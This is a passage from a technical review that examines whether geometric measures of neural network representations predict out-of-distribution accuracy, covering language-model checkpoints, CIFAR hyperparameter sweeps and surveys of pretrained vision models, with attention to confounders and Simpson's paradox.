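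In a run of 20 checkpoints where the jump in accuracy is equally likely to come at any checkpoint, it would fall within one checkpoint of the turn about 15% of the time by chance. The five Pythia models in the TriviaQA comparison are not independent, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order with the same settings. If they were independent, the chance of all five matching would be about 1 in 13,000. If the shared conditions fix both the turn and the jump, the five models provide only one observation, and the chance is 15%. The phases also appear in a second model family, OLMo-2, but the TriviaQA comparison covers only Pythia. Runs with different data orders and learning-rate schedules would provide more evidence than further Pythia sizes.

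A simplified model suggests that the shared conditions matter. Li and colleagues analysed a linear network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The network learns frequent tokens first, and directions that already carry a lot of variance grow fastest. When there are fewer dimensions than tokens, rare tokens have to reuse the dominant directions, which lowers RankMe. Compression disappeared when they made all tokens equally common, gave the network enough dimensions or replaced the loss with squared error. The phases may therefore be a by-product of token frequencies and the loss. They could still help the model, but training could also produce the geometry and the abilities separately.

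Another of their experiments casts some doubt on the idea that compression gathers useful information into the dominant directions. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, which are the ones compression strengthens most, SciQ accuracy fell to between 15.5% and 23.2%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing those ten directions changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

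### Fine-tuning and out-of-distribution loss

Fine-tuning changes the geometry again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages. The first two were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. RankMe rose during both. It fell during the third stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

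The abstract links the first two stages to better in-distribution performance and worse OOD robustness. The evidence comes from a different model and a different comparison. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from OLMo-2 1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They then measured loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations and, as the OOD test, on AlpacaFarm, a related dataset. Checkpoints with more pretraining had lower in-distribution loss after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report in the main text that OOD loss rose, but a figure caption in the longer version of the paper has the more cautious wording "saturates or gets slightly worse".

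RankMe rises during fine-tuning in Tülu, and OOD loss worsens slightly with longer pretraining in OLMo-2. Neither experiment measures both RankMe and OOD performance over the same fine-tuning run, and the OOD test covers supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimisation. The OOD test also measures loss rather than accuracy, and loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same.

To compare chat quality, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint once on Anthropic-HH and once on AlpacaFarm, then used another language model to judge the two versions' answers to a test resembling AlpacaFarm. With longer pretraining, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate against the AlpacaFarm version fell from 14% to 9%. The gap between the two versions therefore widened, but this may be because the AlpacaFarm version improved rather than because the Anthropic-HH version got worse.

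### Does the sign change?

It is tempting to conclude that a high RankMe is good in one stage of training and bad in another. The answer depends on the outcome:

| Stage | RankMe | Downstream or in-distribution performance | OOD performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, expansion | Rises | SciQ improves | Not measured |
| Pretraining, compression | Falls | SciQ and TriviaQA improve | Not measured |
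| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises | In-distribution loss improves (in OLMo-2) | Loss flat or slightly worse (in OLMo-2) |
| Reinforcement learning | Falls | Better with 16 attempts per problem, worse with 256 | Not measured |

The correlation with general performance changes sign even within pretraining. Li and colleagues measured OOD performance only after fine-tuning, so there is no pretraining result to compare it with. The SciQ correlations and the OOD losses concern different outcomes, so they are not directly comparable.

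OLMo-2 1B's RankMe correlates at −0.62 with SciQ accuracy over pretraining, which suggests that RankMe mostly falls as the model improves. In the fine-tuning experiment, however, checkpoints with longer pretraining have a higher RankMe. These results can both be true if the fine-tuned checkpoints come from a period when the representations were expanding again, like the one Li and colleagues saw late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model. But then pretraining length and RankMe increase together in those checkpoints, and either could account for the worse OOD loss.

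### Intrinsic dimension depends on the layer and the prompt

RankMe and intrinsic dimension need not rise and fall together. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) used TwoNN and two related estimators to measure intrinsic dimension at each layer of 28 models, including Pythia, as they answered multiple-choice questions. In the output of each layer's feed-forward block, intrinsic dimension typically rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. For most models, the peak was close to the layer where a confident answer first appeared.

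Comparing checkpoints is complicated because intrinsic dimension rises and falls across layers. If training raised accuracy and the peak in the middle layers but lowered the dimension of the last layer, intrinsic dimension would correlate positively with accuracy in the middle layers and negatively at the last. Joshi and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt made the rise and fall steeper, although the weights were the same. Researchers studying Pythia checkpoints therefore have to fix the layer and the prompt before looking at accuracy, or they could choose among several results. The accuracy here is also general question-answering accuracy, so a correlation with it would be little evidence about OOD accuracy.

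### Predicting how well a checkpoint fine-tunes

Li and colleagues suggest that geometry could help developers choose which checkpoint to fine-tune. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tests this much more cleanly than a single training run can. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language-style networks that differed only in random seed, all for 656,000 steps, so training progress cannot explain the differences between them.

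The pretraining data contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test examples mixed the two groups. The networks' final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

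| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with OOD accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Geometric summaries, including effective rank and participation ratio | At most 0.16 in magnitude |
| Linear probe for the answer | +0.32 |
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 |

With 278 separate runs, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 extends only to 0.27, so the analysis is very unlikely to have missed a strong relationship. The pretraining loss was a better predictor, but it was poor at identifying the best networks. The 27 networks with the lowest loss included two of the top 15, while the 27 with the highest probe scores included seven. Unlike the geometric summaries, however, the probe needs labelled examples of the new task.

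The representation still affects OOD accuracy. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the networks' internal representations, and OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the same coordinates among the cities, it stayed at 17%. The true and shuffled maps contain the same points, so they have the same dimension, the same spread and the same value on any other measure that ignores which point belongs to which city. Such measures can't show whether each city is in the right place, which the networks needed.

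They also trained two poor networks to imitate a good network's representations, and continued this during fine-tuning. OOD accuracy rose to 28% and 27%, compared with 7% when they imitated the good network's outputs instead. The method also worked in Pythia-160M, where accuracy on questions that combine two separately learned facts rose from 22% to 40%. But the weak correlations with geometric summaries were found only in the small networks and their artificial world.

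Several other 2026 studies look for predictors outside the representations:

- **Flatness.** *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuned models on customers' tasks, a measure of general performance. Validation loss ranked their quality with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The flatness of the loss around the final weights added no reliable information among models with the same loss.
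- **Sensitivity.** *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a score for how strongly a checkpoint responds to small disturbances. Adding it to simple features, such as the size of the training step, reduced prediction error by 14.5%. With ten checkpoints from one run, the 95% interval ran from −3.3% to 30.7%.
- **Solution density.** *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines this as the probability that a random change to the weights improves a model's score by at least a chosen margin. If 30 of 1,000 random changes raise accuracy by five points or more, the density at that margin is 3%. It increases with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. That doesn't establish whether it can rank checkpoints of one model, where size is constant, or predict OOD accuracy.

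A more direct approach is to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly and measure its score. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that scores usually rise in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data, so a few short runs give both a starting score and a rate of improvement. The study calls this *learning aptitude* and finds that a checkpoint's score before fine-tuning does not fully capture it. Fine-tuning takes more compute than calculating RankMe, but it measures what the developer wants to know, at least for general performance.

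Behavioural tests that need little compute are another option. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints problems with a misleading pattern, such as sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 until the last one breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining. A geometric measure that follows three broad phases could not predict a collapse and recovery within 40 billion tokens, because it would have to change abruptly at the same checkpoints to do so.

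Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned two checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, the first was also more robust to attacks in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer (53% against 21%). The better checkpoint also beat the final one from pretraining. These results measure OOD performance, since the fine-tuning data did not resemble the tests, but they come from a handful of checkpoints picked for their consistent scores, and most checkpoints are less consistent. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation of scores across checkpoints was only 0.43, so a checkpoint that avoids relying on a false pattern in one dataset may well rely on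 it in another.

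## Controlled training sweeps at matched in-distribution accuracy

Researchers can avoid most of the confounding from training progress by comparing finished networks instead of checkpoints. In a *sweep*, they train one architecture many times with different *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training such as the learning rate and weight decay. They keep the networks that reach similar in-distribution accuracy and test whether a geometric measure predicts which ones do better on shifted data. Every network has trained for the same number of epochs, so differences in epoch number can't explain a correlation.

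### The sweep by Chou and colleagues

Chou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they trained 48 networks with SGD, which applies the same learning rate to every weight, and another 48 with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Each set of 48 covered every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. They also trained two more sizes each of ResNet and VGG with SGD. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate falling smoothly to zero.

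The networks all had more than 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. Chou and colleagues froze them and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, they also trained probes on a subset of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels.

The table gives Pearson's r between each measure, computed on CIFAR-10 test images, and the probe's accuracy on the new classes. A positive correlation for NC1 means that less collapsed networks did better.

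| Networks | Test accuracy | NC1 | Numerical rank | Participation ratio | GLUE effective dimension | GLUE utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.59 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.74 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | +0.87 | +0.30 | +0.90 | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | +0.82 | +0.50 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | +0.28 | +0.65 | +0.68 | +0.86 | +0.89 |
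| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | +0.53 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.66 | +0.64 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | +0.76 | +0.41 | +0.82 | +0.77 | +0.90 | +0.87 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | +0.41 | −0.50 | +0.69 | +0.24 | +0.79 | +0.71 |
| MobileNet, AdamW | +0.12 | −0.33 | +0.72 | +0.91 | +0.94 | +0.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | +0.51 | +0.05 | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.70 | +0.62 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | +0.45 | −0.27 | +0.78 | +0.89 | +0.95 | +0.94 |
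| ResNet-34, SGD | −0.16 | +0.32 | +0.60 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.78 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.53 | +0.79 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| VGG-13, SGD | −0.49 | +0.66 | +0.89 | +0.67 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| VGG-16, SGD | −0.87 | +0.89 | +0.42 | +0.93 | +0.92 | +0.93 |
| ResNet-18, SGD (ImageNet) | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.65 | +0.76 | +0.77 | +0.71 |
| VGG-19, SGD (ImageNet) | −0.90 | +0.86 | +0.30 | +0.85 | +0.91 | +0.91 |

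Effective dimension and utility both correlated positively with new-class accuracy in all 16 rows, and every coefficient was at least 0.62. Chou and colleagues state the reverse in one sentence of their conference poster, but the correlations printed on it are all positive. An earlier version of the study, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, reported the same result for dimension. Correlations were similarly strong when the geometry was measured on training images instead of test images.

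Neural collapse fails as a predictor because the sign of its relationship with out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the optimiser. Among VGG-19 networks, the less collapsed ones did much better on new classes when trained with SGD (+0.87) but worse when trained with AdamW (−0.50). MobileNet and DenseNet-121 show the same reversal. An engineer who used the SGD results to choose among VGG-19 networks trained with AdamW would therefore tend to choose the wrong one.

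Numerical rank always has the right sign, but it is weak for VGG-19 with SGD, at +0.30 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It beats effective dimension for VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 with SGD, two of the three settings where effective dimension is weakest. Because of these two results, the task can't be the whole explanation for why neural collapse and numerical rank miss detail, though Chou and colleagues suspect the reason is that neither was designed around classification. The participation ratio, which also ignores the task, does about as well as effective dimension in most settings but almost fails for VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B0 with AdamW.

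The 48 networks in each row are not fully independent observations, because three seeds with the same hyperparameters may give very similar networks. In the worst case, there are effectively only 16 observations, one for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. A correlation across 16 points must reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, and the correlation for effective dimension exceeds that in every row.

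### How closely were the networks matched?

Chou and colleagues describe in-distribution accuracy as a weak and inconsistent predictor of new-class accuracy. It is inconsistent but not always weak. For VGG-19 with SGD, its correlation of −0.96 is stronger than that of any geometric measure. But the correlation is positive in all five AdamW rows and negative in eight of the nine SGD rows for CIFAR-100, so using it for prediction requires knowing the sign in advance.

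It also means the matching is only approximate. In a band from 88% to 95%, the worst network can make more than twice as many errors as the best, and the differences inside the band clearly matter. The band may be wider than stated, because the accuracy axis in the poster's plot of the AdamW networks starts at 82%. Training accuracy isn't fully matched either. Every network is above 99%, but for ResNet-18 with SGD the remaining differences correlate with new-class accuracy at +0.73, close to the +0.80 for effective dimension.

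Could these leftover differences in accuracy explain the result for dimension? The partial correlation would settle it, but calculating it requires the correlation between dimension and in-distribution accuracy, which Chou and colleagues don't report. The published numbers do set a lower limit. If dimension correlates with new-class accuracy at a, and test accuracy correlates with it at b, where b is the weaker of the two, then whatever the missing correlation is, the partial correlation is at least

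√((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

For ResNet-50 with SGD, a = 0.80 and b = −0.05, so the partial correlation is at least 0.80. For MobileNet with SGD, where b is −0.89, the partial correlation is still at least 0.51. This lower bound is about 0.4 or higher in every row except the two for VGG-19 with SGD. In the CIFAR-100 row for VGG-19, test accuracy is the stronger predictor, and the partial correlation could be zero.

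Replacing test accuracy with training accuracy in the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.45 across all 16 rows. So neither kind of accuracy alone can account for the link between dimension and new-class accuracy in most of these sweeps. This result is much stronger than any from the single-run studies. The calculation doesn't control for both kinds of accuracy at once, and it assumes linear relationships.

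### On corrupted images the result disappears

Chou and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, without probes. They show results for six of the 19 corruption types (Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression), using the five architectures trained with SGD. In-distribution test accuracy was the best predictor, though it sometimes failed, and the geometric patterns differed across corruptions. They conclude that the link between compressed classes and poor accuracy is "specific to class-level shifts" and does not extend to corruption.

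This comparison isolates the type of shift unusually well because it changes only the test and keeps the same design, training data and measures.

How does this square with the single training run in which Hazratian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.9 between torsion and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C? The two groups' main claims differ in both design and type of shift:

| | Corrupted images | New classes |
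|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Torsion correlates at about −0.9 | No clean test |
| Finished networks from a sweep | Test accuracy predicts best | Effective dimension correlates at +0.62 to +0.95 |

The two studies also used different measures. Chou and colleagues did not compute torsion or curvature, and Hazratian and Zia did not compute the GLUE measures. Their most similar measures both reflect how tightly each class is packed. In their single run, Hazratian and Zia found that shorter H₀ lifetimes, which indicate tighter classes, went with better OOD accuracy (ρ = −0.70). In Chou and colleagues' sweep, a larger average distance within classes went with better accuracy on new classes in all 16 settings, with correlations from +0.35 to +0.92. The signs are opposite, as we would expect if tight classes help under corruption and hurt when the classes change.

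The range of in-distribution accuracy probably matters a great deal for the two remaining results, which are in the corruption column. The checkpoint from epoch 60 of the ResNet-18 run scored 71.25% on CIFAR-10.1. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, this corresponds to about 85% on the ordinary test set, which would have been too low for the sweep. The trained network scored 95.3% on the ordinary test set, so accuracy varied by at least ten points within the run, and earlier checkpoints were probably worse.

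A geometric measure that adds no information to in-distribution accuracy could still correlate strongly with accuracy on corrupted images across training checkpoints, yet predict it much less well than in-distribution accuracy does among finished networks. Suppose that corrupted accuracy simply follows in-distribution accuracy, and that the measure is in-distribution accuracy plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points across the checkpoints, the measure will correlate with corrupted accuracy at 8 / √(8² + 2²) ≈ 0.97. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points among finished networks, the correlation will be only 1.5 / √(1.5² + 2²) = 0.60.

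I would not say torsion is such a measure, because nobody has computed it on a sweep like this one. Doing so would be a fair test. Hazratian and colleagues could also run an easier test by reporting how well in-distribution accuracy predicts CIFAR-10-C accuracy across their 21 checkpoints.

### Higher dimension is better only up to a point

Untrained networks have very high manifold dimension and generalise badly, so the positive relationship between dimension and out-of-distribution accuracy must reverse at some point. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to networks that have learned useful features and reach comparable in-distribution accuracy. In an untrained network, high dimension means only that training has not yet organised the representations.

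The sweep does not show where the turning point is, so the advice to prefer the network with higher dimension and utility is safe only when choosing among networks similar to those in the sweep. It would be a poor rule for deciding when to stop training, because it could favour checkpoints that have barely started to learn. It also gives no target for deliberately raising dimension.

### Hyperparameters as confounders

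In a sweep, hyperparameters take the place of the epoch number as confounders, as the learning rate did in the study by Tan and colleagues. Weight decay, for example, can affect both geometry and transfer:

weight decay → geometry

weight decay → new-class accuracy (by other routes)

Strong weight decay might squeeze the classes into fewer dimensions and, separately, make the features less useful for new classes. Dimension would then predict new-class accuracy without contributing to it. Take eight invented networks:

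| Weight decay | Effective dimension | New-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 50% |
| Strong | 2 | 52% |
| Strong | 3 | 50% |
| Strong | 3 | 52% |
| Weak | 4 | 60% |
| Weak | 4 | 62% |
| Weak | 5 | 60% |
| Weak | 5 | 62% |

Across all eight networks, the correlation is 0.88, similar to many in the sweep. But it is exactly zero among the four networks with strong weight decay and among the four with weak weight decay, so dimension does not help predict out-of-distribution accuracy once we know the weight decay.

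Chou and colleagues report a plain correlation for each architecture and optimiser, pooled over all learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Their results are equally compatible with this invented case and with a real effect of geometry. The range of hyperparameters also affects how strong the correlation looks, because a confounder can have more influence over a wider range. With SGD, Chou and colleagues varied weight decay by a factor of 8 for the ResNets and 27 for the VGGs.

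### Holding hyperparameters fixed

Researchers had earlier faced the same problem in predicting the *generalisation gap*, the difference between accuracy on training data and on ordinary test data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures, most computed from a network's weights. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations of seven hyperparameters with three values each. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

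They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of epochs. Otherwise, they argue, one could predict the gap from the training loss alone. Even the small remaining differences in loss around 0.01 correlated slightly with the gap. Chou and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 epochs, which may be why training accuracy is still informative in some of their sweeps.

Jiang and colleagues' *granulated* coefficient compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. They compute Kendall's τ within each such group, average the results for each hyperparameter, and then average over all seven hyperparameters. They illustrate the difference from ordinary τ with a measure that reflects a network's depth but is otherwise random. Its ordinary τ is 0.362, but its granulated coefficient is only 0.11.

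The average can still hide confounding, because weight decay can drive both the measure and the outcome when it is the only hyperparameter that varies. The separate coefficients are more revealing, because a measure that merely reflects weight decay will do well when weight decay varies but no better than chance when only the learning rate does. With the other six hyperparameters fixed, ranking networks by weight decay alone gave a τ of 0.735 with the gap, nearly as high as the 0.741 for a version of *sharpness*, which describes how easily changes to the weights raise the training loss.

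Their stricter test uses *conditional mutual information* on pairs of networks that share the values of certain hyperparameters. It measures how much knowing which network has the higher measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (certainty). Jiang and colleagues repeat this for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and keep the lowest score. In the invented sweep above, the score would be zero with weight decay held fixed, because the network with the higher dimension is the more accurate one in exactly half of the pairs that differ in both.

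The test identified at least one such measure, which is based on the largest singular values of each layer's weights. It scored 0.22 with batch size held fixed, but only 0.08 with depth held fixed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of its predictive power came from capturing depth. However, their test fixes at most two of the seven hyperparameters, so the others can still act as confounders. They could not fix all seven because each combination of values had only one network, which left nothing to compare.

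### Demanding success in every setting

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory should be judged by the setting where it performs worst, because averaging across settings can conceal a total failure in one of them. For example, a measure that misorders 5% of pairs in nine settings and all the pairs in a tenth has an average error of 14.5%.

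In their version, a setting is a change in one hyperparameter, for example from two layers to three, with everything else fixed. They trained ten networks on each side of the change, compared all 100 pairs, and counted how often each measure predicted the wrong direction. They discarded changes whose effect was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 changes in width. Across more than 1.6 million pairs, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one setting.

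This standard is severe, and Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect any theory to hold under every possible change. They use the failures to find out where a measure works. For example, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but nearly all failed to predict the effects of changes in depth and width.

Later work on the generalisation gap still uses the conditional test. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) scored entries by conditional mutual information, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses the lowest score over pairs of hyperparameters. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Hazratian and colleagues apply the conditional test to geometry and OOD accuracy.

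The published correlations do allow a rough version of the worst-case test. If both quantities are approximately normally distributed, the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order is ½ − arcsin(r)/π. The table applies this to the weakest of the 16 settings for each measure:

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Setting | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | +0.62 | VGG-13, SGD | 29% |
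| Utility | +0.62 | VGG-13, SGD; EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 29% |
| Numerical rank | +0.30 | VGG-19, SGD | 40% |
| Participation ratio | +0.20 | EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 44% |
| NC1 | −0.50 | VGG-19, AdamW | 67% |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | VGG-19, SGD | 91% |

Judged this way, effective dimension and utility are clearly the best of the six measures, and test accuracy is the worst. But each setting mixes 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The test that Dziugaite and colleagues propose would cover the 48 possible changes of one hyperparameter within each setting, and effective dimension might well fail for some of them.

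Chou and colleagues' networks allow a stricter analysis than Jiang and colleagues could run. Within each architecture and optimiser, only learning rate, weight decay and seed vary, and each combination of learning rate and weight decay has three seeds. Subtracting each trio's average dimension and new-class accuracy from its members' values, then correlating the differences, would remove the effects of both hyperparameters. If dimension still predicted new-class accuracy, the hyperparameters could not explain the relationship. A null result would be harder to interpret, because networks that differ only in their seed may have nearly the same dimension. The code is public, so other researchers could run this analysis without designing a new experiment.

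The answer matters less for choosing between models when their hyperparameters are unknown. People who download a trained network often can't find out how much weight decay its developers used, so a measure that only reflected weight decay could still help them choose.

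## Surveys of public pretrained models

Most people who need an image network download a pretrained one, so a geometric measure would be especially useful if it could rank published models. Several surveys test whether any measure can. Published models are harder to compare than the networks in a sweep. In each comparison by Chou and colleagues, the networks shared an architecture and a training set, whereas two published models can differ in architecture, size, training method and training data at once. Any of these differences can affect both geometry and accuracy.

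### 260 vision models

The largest survey, by Arputharaj and colleagues, covers 260 models, mostly from four architecture families. They ran images from six collections through each model and computed seven measures that need no labels. They also fitted a linear probe to each collection and correlated the probe's accuracy with each measure across the models. Most of these tests involve classes that are new to the models, with the main exception being ImageNet, which most of the models were trained on.

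The measures were computed on images from the collection that the probe had to classify, so they are not source-only diagnostics. An engineer would need to gather unlabelled flower photographs before using them.

Many of the models are near-duplicates, such as two ResNet-50s that one team trained with the same method and slightly different settings. Counting these as independent observations would make the results look more certain than they are. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore use a *clustered bootstrap*. They group models that share a base architecture, representation width and training objective, draw whole groups at random with replacement, and recompute the correlation. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the spread of the correlations as the standard error. They also correct for the number of correlations they test.

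The table shows Spearman's ρ with probe accuracy. The third column controls for the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Collection | Intrinsic dimension | Intrinsic dimension, given model size | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 | +0.09 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 | +0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.43 | +0.24 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.21 | +0.38 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | significant | +0.42 |
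| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.02 | +0.46 |

Intrinsic dimension is the only measure that correlates significantly with accuracy on all six collections, and models with lower intrinsic dimension tend to be more accurate on each. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore call it the most reliable measure. But it accounts for only about 3% of the variance in accuracy ranks on Places-365, and RankMe has a stronger correlation on three of the six collections.

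Model size explains part of the result. Among models with similar numbers of parameters, the correlation disappears on Places-365 and shrinks noticeably on CIFAR-100 and Food-101, but it remains strong on ImageNet and Flowers-102.

Two other measures did badly. One was the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value. It had a correlation of +0.55 with accuracy on EuroSAT, but the researchers fitted the probes by least squares, and the condition number affects how well least squares works. When they classified each image by its nearest neighbour instead, most of the condition number's correlations disappeared.

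The other measure, α-ReQ, is the steepness α of the spectrum. Theory predicts that α correlates positively with accuracy among models with α below 1, but the correlation was negative on CIFAR-100 (−0.54), ImageNet (−0.35) and Places-365 (−0.32). On Flowers-102, fitting α to a different part of the spectrum changed the correlation from +0.32 to −0.29.

### Simpson's paradox

A correlation across a mixed group can have the opposite sign to the correlation inside every subgroup, a reversal that statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Take six invented models from two architecture families:

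| Family | Effective dimension | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70% |
| A | 20 | 72% |
| A | 30 | 74% |
| B | 50 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 62% |
| B | 70 | 64% |

Within each family, the correlation between dimension and accuracy is exactly 1. Across all six models it is −0.76, because family B has higher dimension and lower accuracy for some other reason. An engineer who relied on the pooled result to choose a model from family B would pick the one with the lowest dimension, which is the least accurate.

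The survey of 260 models contains a milder case, in which pooling weakens a correlation without reversing it. These are the results for CIFAR-100:

| Measure | All models | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | +0.24 | +0.82 | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.60 |
| RankMe divided by width | −0.14 | +0.27 | −0.54 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.06 | −0.56 |

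RankMe looks weak across all models but is strong within every family. In the 24 combinations of six collections and four families, its correlation is significant in 23, compared with 16 for intrinsic dimension, and RankMe has the stronger correlation in 20. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is the most reliable measure, including across architectures, but their results favour RankMe for choosing among models from one family.

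RankMe may do so well within a family mostly because it reflects the width of the representation (how many numbers it contains), which anyone can look up without running the model. RankMe can't exceed the width, and larger models in a family often have wider representations. Dividing RankMe by the width removes most of its success, leaving only one of the 24 correlations significantly positive and eight significantly negative. Width could even be a cause of higher accuracy, because it gives the probe more inputs. A partial correlation would separate width from geometry better than division does, but the survey doesn't include one for RankMe.

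The width of the representation also helps explain the weak pooled result. One ResNet-50 on the list has 23.5 million parameters and a representation of 2,048 numbers, while a small vision transformer has 21.7 million parameters but a representation of only 384 numbers. RankMe can therefore rank a ResNet above a transformer simply because its representation is wider, and controlling for the number of parameters would not fix this.

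For some measures, the sign of the correlation with accuracy depends on the model family. *Self-Cluster* runs from 0, when the representations point evenly in all directions, to 1, when they all point the same way. Its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is +0.54 among ConvNeXt models and −0.57 among both RegNets and ResNets. Across all models it is −0.09, so a reader who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the measure is unrelated to accuracy.

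The correlations also depend on the training objective. Self-supervised methods train without labels, often by teaching a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. For the 32 self-supervised models, the correlation between Self-Cluster and accuracy is between −0.63 and −0.91 on every collection except EuroSAT. For the 209 supervised models, it is not significant on any collection. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that many self-supervised methods deliberately spread representations out to stop them collapsing to a point, whereas supervised training does not have this aim. Intrinsic dimension is more consistent, but it also works better for self-supervised models. Its correlation with accuracy is significant on five of the six collections for self-supervised models and on three for supervised ones.

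### Intrinsic dimension in self-supervised models

Mordacq and colleagues surveyed 33 models trained on images alone or on images with captions. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the minimum spanning tree of 50,000 representations per model. On ImageNet, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of −0.74 with probe accuracy, compared with +0.49 for RankMe. Results were similar on two datasets of animal and plant photographs and one of scenes.

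They also computed intrinsic dimension on ImageNet and compared it with accuracy on other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlation was still strong. This is closer to a source-only test because the measure uses no images from the test dataset. But many of the models were trained on other data, so ImageNet isn't their source distribution.

The advantage over RankMe is less certain than it appears from the two coefficients. Even if the models were independent, the 95% intervals would overlap in magnitude, at about −0.86 to −0.53 for intrinsic dimension and about +0.18 to +0.71 for RankMe. The models aren't independent, because many belong to the same series, including six versions of DINOv2. The comparison also mixes architectures, which Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge puts RankMe at a disadvantage.

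Their own training experiments are a fairer comparison. They trained one architecture with each of three self-supervised methods, varied the hyperparameters, and used each measure to select a network. The table gives each selected network's probe accuracy on ImageNet and its average probe accuracy on five other datasets.

| Training method | Lowest intrinsic dimension: ImageNet | Highest RankMe: ImageNet | Lowest intrinsic dimension: others | Highest RankMe: others |
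|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 65.5% | 69.1% | 65.0% | 62.9% |
| DINO | 65.5% | 63.6% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| I-JEPA | 66.4% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

Neither RankMe nor intrinsic dimension consistently selects the better network. For VICReg, RankMe selects the better network for ImageNet but the worse one for the other datasets, and for DINO these results are reversed. RankMe's success with VICReg on ImageNet is unsurprising, because VICReg explicitly rewards representations that vary in many directions. Intrinsic dimension has a clear advantage only for I-JEPA, and mainly on ImageNet. A strong correlation across 33 finished models therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure will select a good version of a single model.

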